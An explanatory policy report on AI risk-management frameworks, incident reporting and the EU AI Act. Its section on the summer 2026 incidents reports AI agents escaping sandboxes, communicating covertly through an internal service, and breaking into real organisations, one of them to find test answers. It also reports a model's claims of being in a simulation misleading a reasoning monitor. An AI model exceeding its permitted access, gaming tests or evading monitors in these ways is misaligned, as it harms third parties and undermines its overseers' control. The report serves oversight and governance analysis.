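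The lowest baseline may be no safeguards. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking or dual-use biology tasks in an evaluation by the nonprofit SaferAI. If open-weight models without effective safeguards come out a few months after the best closed ones, companies could invoke their competitor clauses for almost every model they release.

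### Proposed fixes

One remedy is a fixed baseline. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, distinguishes between standards set at a particular time and assessments of the additional risk from a new model. OpenAI already measures biological capability against the tools available in 2021, so a competitor's release cannot move a model into a lower tier. But its competitor clause still allows it to weaken the safeguards that the tier requires. A fixed baseline for safeguards would prevent this, but it would also mean keeping some that no longer prevent much harm.

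Another remedy is to publish a model's absolute risk alongside its marginal risk. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic's risk reports are meant to be candid about absolute risk even when marginal risk is small. Readers could then see absolute risk rise even if each release added little. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) warn in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that measuring risk against competitors could let companies collectively weaken their standards. They argue that an explicit limit on acceptable risk would make such weakening visible, but all 12 companies they assessed scored below 25 percent on setting one.

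Companies could also narrow the clauses, which should cover only deliberate misuse because the argument that attackers will go elsewhere does not apply to accidents or loss of control. An outside evaluator should confirm that the competing model is as capable and less protected, and the relief should end if the competitor improves its safeguards or withdraws the model.

The developer should then estimate how much harm its own safeguards still prevent. If Model B's fraud safeguards cost $3 million a year to run, they would be worth keeping on cost alone until 85 percent of the criminals they blocked had moved elsewhere. Under the stricter ALARP rule, the developer would have to keep them for longer.

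## Checking that a framework is adequate and followed

Developers themselves make most of the decisions described so far, including where a tier begins, how wide its safety margin is and when a shorter assessment will do. Somebody who did not make those decisions should check whether the framework is adequate and whether staff follow it. These are separate checks because a company can do well on one and badly on the other. A framework is adequate if following it would keep the risk acceptable, and a checker can judge much of this by reading the framework alongside the test results. To find out whether staff follow it, the checker can examine release records and access logs and conduct interviews.

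### Who owns, oversees and audits a risk

Banks and other regulated companies usually separate the people who take a risk from those who monitor it and those who audit both. Commitment 8 of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* applies this separation to AI developers and adds oversight by the board.

| Responsibility | What it involves | Who would normally hold it |
|---|---|---|
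| Ownership | Managing the risk and responding to serious incidents | Executives who run the work that creates the risk, such as the head of research |
| Support and monitoring | Helping the owners, checking their work and carrying out risk assessments | An executive with no responsibility for research or products, such as a chief risk officer |
| Assurance | Giving the board evidence that risk management works | The head of internal audit, with outside auditors where appropriate |
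| Oversight | Supervising the whole process | A committee of the board or another independent body |

Making the head of research responsible for a risk can make sense, even though that person wants to finish the model, because he or she controls the staff and the schedule and can fix a problem quickly. If a separate safety department owned the risk, researchers could treat safety as somebody else's job.

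The arrangement works only if the risk officer is independent. In the earlier example, Model C would stay below its cyber-attack tier if the developer cut the allowance for better prompting from 10 points to 6. If the head of research proposed that cut, the risk officer should ask for the evidence, and the board committee should hear about any disagreement before release. The auditor would later check that both happened. If one executive ran both research and risk, the cut could go through unquestioned.

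Signatories must also give the people responsible for managing risk suitable staff, money, information and computing power, because a risk officer who cannot run tests has to rely on the research team's results. The EU Code suggests several signs of a healthy risk culture that a checker can look for. Anonymous surveys can show whether staff feel able to raise concerns, which matters because staff often know about a shortcut long before an auditor does. Records can show whether managers acted on the concerns they received. Another sign is that the company does not retaliate against people who report risks to the authorities. This evidence takes little effort to collect.

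Model A's developer has no duty to do any of this, but it could do a small version with little effort. The product manager could own the risk, the finance director could monitor it, and one board member could check a sample of decisions. Suppose the firm makes 300 changes a year to the model or its settings, and its framework requires a short safety check before each one. The board member picks 30 changes at random and asks for the records. If staff skipped the check for 10 percent of changes, the board member has about a 96 percent chance of finding at least one of them. If they skipped it for only 1 percent, the chance falls to 27 percent. In an afternoon, the board member can therefore detect a habit of ignoring the framework, but will probably miss an occasional lapse.

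### Model reports and framework assessments

A regulator usually starts with documents. Under Commitment 7, each signatory must send the European AI Office a Model Report before release, with enough evidence for officials to question the signatory's reasoning. The report must describe how testers drew out the model's abilities, what access and resources they had, and the known limits of the model's safeguards. It also includes any reports from outside evaluators, who control the publication of their own findings. A signatory that used no outside evaluator must justify that.

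The signatory also has to supply at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Suppose half of Model C's attempts at a hacking task ended because the test computer crashed. Five samples would include at least one crash 97 percent of the time, and the AI Office would know that the low score was weak evidence of the model's hacking ability. If something went wrong in only 1 attempt in 100, five samples would reveal it about 5 percent of the time. The AI Office can ask for more samples. Signatories must also volunteer any attempt that materially affects the understanding of a risk, but they can volunteer only the attempts they have noticed.

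The AI Office should receive the report by the time the model goes on the market. If it thinks the signatory is acting in good faith, it can accept an interim version and wait up to 15 business days for the full one. People may therefore be using the model before the AI Office has all the test results. The rule for later changes is stricter. If a developer deliberately changes a model in a way that undermines the original case for releasing it, the developer must finish the new assessment before customers get the change.

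Signatories assess the framework every 12 months after placing a model on the market. To check adequacy, they ask whether the framework suits the risks from their models, taking into account how they expect to develop and use those models over the next 12 months. To check adherence, they list each departure from the framework with the reasons for it, and make a plan to correct anything that could lead to further departures.

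Three kinds of event should trigger an earlier assessment:

- The company is about to change how it develops models, and it can foresee that this would make a risk unacceptable.
- A serious incident or near miss suggests that a risk is already unacceptable. It may involve another company's model if the two are similar.
- A model's abilities or behaviour have changed materially, or its safeguards have become less effective.

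For a fast-moving developer, a 12-month view may be too short. In the earlier example, if the pace of progress doubled, Model C would reach its next cyber-attack tier in about 13 months, five months before its security programme finished. A 12-month assessment would miss that gap. The board should look ahead for at least as long as the slowest safeguard takes to build.

Signatories must keep a changelog that explains how and why they changed the framework, and give the AI Office the framework's full updated text within five business days of confirming an update. The changelog lets a regulator see whether a company lowered a requirement shortly after a model failed to meet it.

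### Reporting incidents

Early reassessment depends on hearing about incidents. Under Commitment 9, signatories look for them in police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases, as well as in their own logs. They also tell users and downstream firms how to report problems. They need to log relevant information before anything goes wrong, because they may otherwise overwrite the evidence before they learn of the harm.

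The first report of an incident covers the dates, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model's role, and what the company has done or recommends. Root-cause analysis can follow. Reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, so a company's lawyers have one less reason to delay.

| Regime | Incident | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
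| EU Code | Serious cyber-security breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
| EU Code | A death | 10 days |
| EU Code | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of duties that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |
| California (SB 53) | Critical safety incident | 15 days |
| California (SB 53) | Critical safety incident with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |
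| New York (RAISE Act, from January 2027) | Safety incident covered by the act | 72 hours |

The European deadlines seem to depend more on urgency than on severity. An attack on a power grid may still be spreading when the report arrives, so a two-day deadline makes sense even if nobody has died.

Suppose Model C breaks into a supplier's network on 1 March and its developer learns of this on 20 March. Under the EU Code, the first report is due by 25 March. If the developer files it that day, an update is due by 22 April unless it has resolved the incident. If it resolves the incident on 30 April, the final report is due by 29 June. The developer must keep the records for at least five years.

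The same break-in might not be reported to California, because SB 53 defines a critical safety incident narrowly. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. The definition also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, and cases where a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. An ordinary theft of data by an agent would probably fall outside all of these. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the law did not cover the summer's most prominent case. OpenAI, whose models were responsible, afterwards asked the state to strengthen the law, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

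A narrow definition of a reportable incident defeats much of SB 53's purpose. The Carnegie report *Trust but Verify*, co-written by Ziosi, describes the law as a way to generate evidence for later policy, and concludes that California needs to make sure the government gets enough information on serious incidents. Aviation investigators get much of this kind of evidence from near misses. Reporting everything would overwhelm a small agency, but a short monthly list of near misses would be a proportionate addition to full reports on serious harm.

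The EU Code has a different weakness. Its reporting deadlines start when a signatory learns, or suspects with reasonable likelihood, that its model was involved in an incident. A signatory cannot wait for certainty, but one with poor monitoring may discover a break-in months after it happened and still report on time.

### How published frameworks score

Outsiders can grade a company's published framework without access to its records. In the most detailed attempt, a December 2025 study, Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI assessed the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They gave each company a score on each criterion, with supporting quotations, their reasoning and suggestions for improvement.

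Anthropic scored highest, with 34 percent, and Cohere lowest, with 8 percent. The median was 18 percent. Cohere has signed the Canadian Code, so a developer can be a signatory and still have a framework that leaves out most of what these assessors looked for.

To find out what was achievable, the researchers combined the highest score any company received on each criterion into an imaginary best framework.

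| Area | Median | Combined best practice |
|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 54% |
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

Governance has the largest gap, at 55 percentage points. Companies have the least excuse here, because appointing a risk officer requires no scientific discovery. Yet the median score for having a dedicated risk executive was zero, and only Anthropic described such a position in detail. Seven of the 12 companies also scored zero on internal audit. Risk analysis has the lowest ceiling, which fits the earlier finding that its methods are still immature.

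Most companies also scored near zero on looking for unknown risks. Their frameworks focused on set categories such as weapons and hacking, and had no process for noticing dangers outside them. For loss of control, companies typically described research they hoped to do rather than safeguards they would apply.

Many commitments are worded too vaguely to check. Frameworks often use phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" for major decisions, including a pause in development. Suppose that under one framework for Model C, the company promises to consider additional safeguards if risks become severe. Under another, it promises to withhold the model once its adjusted hacking score reaches 60 percent, until a monitor catches 95 percent of harmful actions in a test. An auditor can check whether the company kept the second promise, but almost anything the company did would satisfy the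 first. The wording also matters legally, because a company can be fined in California for violating its own framework.

Some commitments had weakened between versions of the frameworks. Without a changelog and stated reasons, outsiders could not easily tell whether a company had learned something or wanted more freedom.

The scores, including Anthropic's 34 percent, grade what companies wrote, not how much of their risk they control. A company would gain points as soon as it promised outside audits, but none for audits it already used and did not mention. The assessors paid more attention to whether a commitment was present than to its quality, and two reasonable assessors could score the same sentence differently. The criteria rest on a proposal that Siméon Campos, one of the researchers, also helped write, and someone who preferred another approach to risk management would choose different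 criteria.

The ratings also predate the companies' 2026 revisions, some of which would probably raise a score and others lower it. The low marks for governance are still useful as a list of questions to ask, but an investor or regulator should not use the 2025 ranking to compare the companies today.

### The incidents of summer 2026

In July 2026, two of the companies in the study found that their agents had broken into other organisations' computers during safety tests. These cases are better evidence about conduct than any document.

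OpenAI runs many of its tests in sandboxes, isolated computers meant to keep a model away from the outside world. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents in training began using an internal software service as a message board in May, and then used the service to reach the internet. An internal team saw some of this in late May, but the leaders who dealt with the resulting security problem in early July did not know about the message board or understand how much the agents were communicating.

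Engineers rebuilt the service and resumed hacking tests, and by 8 July the agents were online again. On 11 July they broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data, to look for the answers to a test. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself, reported it to law enforcement and disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI's own alert came three days later. The company connected the two events on 20 July and informed Hugging Face and the public on 21 July.

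The first account was incomplete. A week later, OpenAI (2026) added that the agents had also used accounts on four other services. In August, METR and Redwood Research, a safety research group, published an independent investigation. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that METR found roughly 700 agents had attacked Hugging Face over six days, while earlier accounts had suggested one or two agents.

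OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records, as the EU Code intends when a similar model causes an incident. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 test runs. In six of them, Claude models gained unauthorised access to three real organisations. An outside testing partner had built the exercises. Because of a misunderstanding between the partner and Anthropic, the test machines had internet access, although Claude was told they did not.

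The three models behaved differently:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target. It recognised that the company was real and continued.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed, then used stolen credentials to enter a security company's systems. This happened separately from the UK government test of the same model described earlier.
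- An internal research model broke into one company's application and stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

In August, Anthropic found a fourth case that its first search had missed. The case dated from January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (Muncaster, 2026) reported it on 10 September.

| Event | OpenAI and Hugging Face | Anthropic's first three cases | Anthropic's fourth case |
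|---|---|---|---|
| Agents broke in | 11 July | From April | January |
| Company identified the case | 20 July | 24 July | August |
| Company told those affected | 21 July | 27 July, except one it had not yet reached | By 10 September |
| Company told the public | 21 July | 30 July | By 10 September |

Within three days of understanding what had happened in July, both companies had told the victims they could reach. Detection was much slower. OpenAI took nine days to identify the Hugging Face break-in, about eight weeks after its agents first reached the internet. Anthropic took around three months to find the earliest of its first three cases and at least six months to find the fourth. The two victims it initially reached had not noticed anything either. Reporting deadlines would not have shortened these delays, because the companies did not yet know they had anything to report.

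A board should therefore ask how long its company takes to detect an incident, as well as how quickly it reports one. It can measure detection time by having a trusted team stage a harmless break-out and recording when somebody raises the alarm. OpenAI's experience in May suggests that the board could also trace how far one worrying observation got from the employee who made it towards the executive who needed it.

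Random sampling would have been almost useless here, because five runs drawn from all 141,006 would have had about a 1 in 4,700 chance of including one of the six. Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts, using an automated scan for signs of internet access to select 9.2 million (2 percent) for Claude to review more closely. It found the same four cases and no others of similar severity.

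Automated monitoring can fail too. When Anthropic tested newer monitors on the first three cases, its live blocking monitors reliably caught the behaviour. But a monitor that reads a model's reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 case, because the model's repeated statements that it was in a simulation misled the monitor as well. An auditor should replay known incidents through a company's monitors instead of accepting a general accuracy figure.

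The company also had to correct its explanation. In July it considered the cases closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models. By September it had concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and had pursued their tasks recklessly. Its pre-release tests had not indicated misbehaviour this severe. A quick report with a firm explanation can mislead a regulator, which is a good argument for the EU Code's system of an early factual report followed by updates.

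Anthropic had the highest score in the study by Stelling and colleagues, yet it missed one break-in for at least six months. One company's record cannot show that better frameworks make no difference, but it does confirm that a framework's score is no substitute for evidence about monitoring.

Regulators have had trouble getting that evidence. California sued OpenAI on 16 November under its unfair business practices law. The state alleges that the company admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times in testing but refused to give details of all the incidents it knew of (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). No court has ruled on these claims. If they are true, voluntary disclosure gave the public only a small part of the information.

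The European Commission is also examining OpenAI and Anthropic. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that it was still assessing their replies in early December. *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) raises the question of whether the AI Act covers models that escape during testing.

### Outside assessors inside the companies

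Anthropic found its fourth case while assembling transcripts for METR to examine, so preparing for an outside review exposed a gap in the company's own search. Anthropic then signed an agreement that gave METR eight weeks to investigate all four cases, with an option to extend. METR could see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and employees had permission to share confidential information with it.

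In October 2026, METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* reported gaps in how OpenAI had monitored its internal AI agents. OpenAI now monitors every reinforcement learning run and every evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, according to its *How we detect frontier model misalignment*. An assessor with access to computing records could check that claim. If training and testing used 100 million chip-hours in a month and the monitored runs account for 97 million, OpenAI should be able to explain the other 3 million.

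Both companies have since made longer arrangements for this kind of access. Anthropic announced its terms on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators*, and OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

| Term | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded assessors | Six METR staff | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Within a scope agreed with each organisation |
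| Right to publish | Anthropic cannot veto reports | Assessors publish independently |
| Company's control over reports | Can require narrow redactions | Can redact confidential information and request delays |

Anthropic's terms are better suited to finding problems that nobody expected. The January break-in was recorded in transcripts that the company's first search had missed, and an assessor with a fixed scope might have had no reason to look there. OpenAI's arrangement brings in more organisations, with different methods, so they are less likely to all miss the same problem. Anthropic also uses other evaluators, but they have less access and more limited rights to publish.

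Redaction may matter more than the lack of a veto, as METR's heavily redacted October assessment of AI research at Anthropic illustrates. Companies have legitimate secrets, including details that would help attackers. A reasonable compromise would be to let the assessor state in every report whether the redacted material would change a reader's view of the risk, and to give regulators the full text.

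Delays can also make a report less useful. If OpenAI asked for a three-month delay and the assessor agreed, the report might describe a model the company had already replaced. A public limit of a few weeks, with an exception for unfixed security flaws, would reduce that problem.

Anthropic compares its assessors to the examiners who work inside large banks. Both have daily access, but bank examiners work for a regulator and banks cannot refuse them, whereas these assessors are there because the companies agreed to it. They can tell the public that a company is ignoring its framework, but they cannot order the company to follow it.

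### Signs that a framework is out of proportion

A checker with limited time could start with these signs. The first five suggest that a framework is too weak, and the last three that it demands too much:

- No model ever reaches a tier, even as the company advertises large gains in the same ability.
- The company moves a threshold or shrinks a safety margin after seeing a result, and nobody independent approves the change.
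- The yearly assessment finds no departures from the framework, despite hundreds of releases and updates.
- The company usually learns of incidents from victims or journalists.
- Staff complete every document on time, but nobody can name a release that the documents delayed, restricted or changed.
- A minor update to an internal document tool like Model A goes through the same tests as a new agent like Model C.
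- Filters block many harmless requests, and the company has no estimate of how many dangerous ones they stop.
- Safety staff spend so much time on reports about small risks that they postpone tests for the serious ones.

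## How the EU AI Act compares

Under the Canadian Code, each developer decides how much risk management is proportionate. The EU's legislators made much of that decision in advance by writing risk tiers into the AI Act. A company can usually find its tier mainly from its product's intended use and its model's training compute, without estimating the probability or severity of any harm.

### Two ways of sorting risk

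The Act distinguishes AI systems from the models inside them. A system is a finished tool, such as a chatbot or a program that ranks job applicants. The Act sorts systems by use, and *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026), a European Parliament briefing, lists four levels of risk. Most of the examples below come from the European Commission's overview, *AI Act*.

| Level of risk | Examples | Main requirement | Start date |
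|---|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Social scoring; emotion recognition at work or school; tools that make sexual images of real people without consent | Prohibition | February 2025, or December 2026 for sexual images |
| High | Sorting job applications; scoring exams; credit scoring; safety parts in surgical robots | Risk management, documentation, human oversight and a compliance assessment before sale | December 2027 or August 2028 |
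| Transparency | Chatbots; deepfakes | Telling people that they are dealing with AI; marking generated content | August 2026 |
| Minimal | Spam filters | Nothing specific to this level | None |

This scheme depends on a system having a definite use. The high-risk list covers systems "intended to be used" for purposes such as recruitment, and the intended purpose is the one the provider states in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. The developer of a general-purpose model may not state a specific purpose, even if its customers use the model for hundreds of different ones.

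The Commission's April 2021 proposal sorted AI only by use, and legislators added rules for general-purpose models during the negotiations. According to the European Commission, developers need to understand these models well enough that other firms can build on them and fulfil those firms' own duties. If the rules applied only to finished products, a thousand firms might each have to test for a fault that only the developer could repair. The rules would also not cover dangers that arise before there is a product, such as the theft of a model's weights.

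The current text of the Act, as given in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), requires providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, inform firms that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training content. The first two duties do not apply to providers of open-source models with public weights, unless the model has systemic risk.

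For models with systemic risk, Article 55 adds four duties:

- Evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing.
- Assess and reduce systemic risks from the model's development, sale or use.
- Track serious incidents and report them without undue delay.
- Give the model and its hardware adequate protection against cyber attacks.

None of these duties sets a numerical requirement. The Act uses a fixed test to decide which models belong in its top tier, but its duties for their developers are almost as open-ended as the Canadian duty.

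### When a model becomes part of a high-risk system

Suppose a software firm uses Model B to build a tool that ranks job applicants, and sells the tool under the firm's own name. The firm is the provider of a high-risk system and must meet the requirements in the table. Model B's developer keeps its duties for the model and must also tell the firm enough about the model's capabilities and limits for the firm to comply. If the developer built the tool itself, it would have both sets of duties.

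This division of duties is proportionate to each company's role. The software firm can check whether its tool ranks women below equally qualified men, a problem that Model B's developer may never see. But the firm cannot retrain the model, so it depends on the developer's documentation. If the developer withholds information it owes the firm, the firm can complain through a dedicated channel that the AI Office opened when enforcement began (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026).

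The Commission alone enforces the rules on models, so it would supervise one company, while national authorities would supervise the other's recruitment tool. Not all of those authorities were ready. Marcelin reports that as of March 2026, seven months after the deadline for naming contact points, the Commission's list had them for only eight of the 27 member states.

### Model B under both schemes

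| Product | Classification | Consequence for Model B's developer |
|---|---|---|
| Model B itself | General-purpose model with presumed systemic risk | All the duties for models, including the four in Article 55 |
| The public chatbot | Transparency duties | Tells users that it is AI, unless this is obvious, and marks its output in a machine-readable way |
| An image generator in the chatbot | Possibly prohibited | Needs adequate safeguards against sexual images of real people |
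| Another firm's recruitment tool | High risk | Supplies documentation, while the other firm has the high-risk duties |

If the chatbot was on sale before August 2026, its developer had until 2 December to start marking the output. The extra duties for Model B itself would no longer apply if the Commission accepted that it has no systemic risk.

The rule on sexual images applies even though nobody designed the chatbot to make them. A provider breaks it if such images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" of the system and it lacks "reasonable and adequate" safety measures. So even the prohibited tier, which should be the simplest, requires judging how much protection is enough.

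Some of Model B's risks fit neither scheme well. Suppose the chatbot has 10 million conversations a day, and one in 10 million leads to a serious injury because the user followed bad health advice, for a total of 365 injuries a year. The chatbot is not a high-risk system, because its developer does not intend it for medical use. The harm may not count as systemic either, because systemic risk has to be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and older chatbots also give bad health advice. Consumer protection and product safety laws still apply, but under the AI Act the developer's clearest duty to these users is to tell them they are talking to a machine.

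### Fixed tiers and open duties

The Canadian Code would deal with bad health advice more directly, because developers following it would assess every reasonably foreseeable harm and manage it proportionately. An open duty like this can cover new products without rewording. It also avoids treating a recruitment tool that ranks 50 applicants a year as more dangerous than a chatbot with millions of users.

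The AI Act's fixed tiers can be slow to adapt, as the case of sexual images shows. In January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation into X after manipulated sexual images from its chatbot Grok appeared on the platform, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The AI Act had no specific ban on such tools, so the Commission used the Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms. A specific ban took effect 11 months after the investigation opened. Under an open duty, a developer would have had to consider this harm from the start.

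Canada's duty to manage risk proportionately is not binding, so no Canadian regulator could have fined a developer that ignored it. Making the duty binding would not completely solve this problem. To punish a breach, a regulator would have to prove that the developer did too little for the risk, which means estimating the risk more convincingly than the developer did. Under the EU AI Act's fixed tiers, a regulator only has to prove, for example, that a tool ranks job applicants and that its provider skipped the required assessment. Companies also benefit from fixed tiers because they can look up their duties before spending money on a product.

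The Commission reviews the lists of high-risk uses and prohibited practices every year, which should catch some mistakes. But it cannot anticipate everything people will do with a general-purpose model. For the most capable models, the EU has combined the two approaches.

| Question | AI Act's use-based tiers | Canadian Code | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has to manage the risk? | Companies whose products have a listed use | Companies that choose to sign | Companies whose models have systemic risk under the Act |
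| Who sets the risk tiers? | Legislators | Nobody has to | Each developer, which must justify them to the AI Office |
| How do the tiers change? | New legislation or a Commission decision | No procedure | The developer updates its framework |
| What can a regulator do? | Fine breaches | Nothing | Fine breaches of the duties in the Act |

### The legal status of the EU Code

The AI Act decides which developers must manage systemic risk, and the EU Code lets each one set risk tiers that suit its own models. This combination follows from Article 56 of the Act, which requires the risk management procedures in a code of practice to be proportionate to the risks and to take their severity and probability into account.

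Independent experts prepared the Code, and signing it is voluntary. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that it is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance with the Act, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Providers can rely on it until European standards bodies publish a harmonised standard. Meeting that standard will give a provider a legal presumption of compliance, which signing the Code does not. The AI Office can monitor whether signatories keep their commitments, but the Commission fines providers for breaches of the Act, and considers those commitments when setting the amount.

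The Commission lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The list also includes Cohere and IBM, which have both signed the Canadian Code. A company without a systemic-risk model can leave out the safety chapter, so fewer than 21 may have accepted it. xAI signed only the safety chapter and must show by other means that it meets the rules on transparency and copyright. Meta did not sign, and the Chinese developers of the open-weight models Kimi K3.1 Pro and GLM-5.3 are not on the list.

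A provider that has not signed must show the Commission that it complies by "alternative adequate means". Meta could submit its own safety framework, but the Commission would probably ask about the gaps. For example, Meta's framework covers weapons, hacking and loss of control, while the EU Code also requires signatories to analyse large-scale manipulation. The Commission's guidelines say that non-signatories can expect more requests for information and will have to give more detail, according to Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

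### What is in force and what legislators postponed

The duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. For models already on the market when the duties began, providers have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

The rules for high-risk systems would have started to apply in August 2026, but legislators postponed them. The change is in *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, which the European Parliament adopted on 16 June. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the amendments, the Omnibus took effect on 27 July and did not roll back any rule already in force.

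| High-risk systems | Delay | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring | 16 months | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 12 months | 2 August 2028 |

Christoph explains that the Commission's proposal had tied the delay to the readiness of technical standards and of the bodies that assess compliance. This is a fair reason, because a company cannot easily prove that it meets a standard that doesn't exist yet. But the delay disadvantages people such as job applicants. A recruitment tool built on Model B could reject them throughout 2027 before its provider had any high-risk duties.

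Systems already on the market when the high-risk rules start to apply are generally exempt unless the provider later changes their design significantly. If the firm launched its recruitment tool in November 2027 and didn't change the design, it could sell the tool for years without complying. Systems intended for public authorities are an exception and must comply by August 2030.

### The Commission's powers

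The Commission can demand documents and information from the provider of any general-purpose model. If the information is insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts. They can use the model remotely and request its source code. The Commission can then require the provider to reduce the risk, and can restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Before most of these steps, the AI Office can open a structured dialogue with the provider, and the Commission can make any resulting commitments legally binding.

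A regulator could use these powers to challenge a developer's own safety margin. Suppose, as in the earlier example, Model C's developer keeps the model just below its cyber-attack tier by cutting the allowance for better prompting from 10 points to 6. The Commission could ask for the evidence behind the lower number. If that evidence was weak, testers from the AI Office could try better prompts. If they raised the measured score by the full 10 points, the Commission would have a strong case for demanding the higher tier's safeguards.

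Under Article 93, the Commission can order a company to reduce systemic risk only after an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". Its ability to test models therefore limits how much it can achieve. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the evaluation unit had 36 staff when the powers took effect. If the unit had to supervise 30 models, it would have about one person for each, whereas METR has six people inside Anthropic alone. A scientific panel of 60 independent experts can also help and can alert the AI Office to new risks.

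The Commission can fine a model provider that breaks the rules, refuses to give information or access, or ignores a required measure. The maximum fine is 3 percent of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

| Developer | Annual revenue | 3 percent of revenue | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 30 million euros | 900,000 euros | 15 million euros |
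| Model B | 300 million dollars | 9 million dollars | 15 million euros |
| Model C | 20 billion dollars | 600 million dollars | 600 million dollars |

The fixed amount is higher for any firm with turnover below 500 million euros, and it equals half a year's revenue for Model A's developer. When an SME breaks the rules on systems, however, the maximum fine is the lower of the two amounts, so breaching a chatbot's transparency duties could cost Model A's developer at most 900,000 euros. The article on model fines does not give SMEs the same protection, although the Commission must take proportionality into account. There is no obvious reason for the seventeenfold difference between the two limits.

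### The first requests for information

The AI Office sent its first formal requests to model providers on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained the power to do so. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their Article 55 duties. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers in the EU, describes the AI Office's approach before August as very cooperative. He thinks the office now expects companies to have already classified their models and drafted their documents.

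The summer's break-ins by AI agents made the Commission's questions more pointed. On 11 September a Commission spokesman said it was "high time" for the providers to "get their house in order" and that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). In October Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, disclosed requests about security, external evaluation and the monitoring of models. The requests went to OpenAI and Anthropic after the AI Office judged the documents the companies had volunteered to be insufficient, according to *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), a summary of Euronews's report.

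The Commission has since asked how many incidents there were, where they affected the EU and how the companies have changed their practices. It has also asked about reports that new models are harder to monitor, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). In early December, Stanciuc relayed a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open that month or in January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission was assessing the replies.

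Any investigation will have to deal with the Act's exemption for research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Lawyers dispute that the Act extends that far, Constantin (2026) reported in October in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*.

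The Act's text supports arguments both for and against applying it to a model that escapes during internal work. Article 55 requires providers to manage systemic risks from a model's development, which would mean little if all internal work were exempt. But the definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a company uses only for research before release. This exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but the Act defines such testing as taking place outside the laboratory to gather data, which hardly describes an agent that escaped by accident. The Commission's case is therefore much stronger if the model was already on sale when it escaped than if it was unreleased. OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed the EU Code, which covers development and internal use, but a voluntary code cannot extend the Act's reach.

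Another difficulty is that the duties already applied when the agents broke in, but the power to fine began only on 2 August 2026, after all the known break-ins. A fine for an incomplete answer to the October questions would be easier to defend in court than a fine for what happened in July.

### Complaints about burden and weak enforcement

Meta refused to sign the EU Code, claiming that it restricts innovation and that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI" (Euronews, 2025). The Commission responds that signing reduces a provider's administrative burden compared with proving compliance in another way, and that the safety chapter is relevant only to the small number of companies with the most advanced models. Meta must still comply with the Act, so refusing to sign mainly changes how it must demonstrate compliance.

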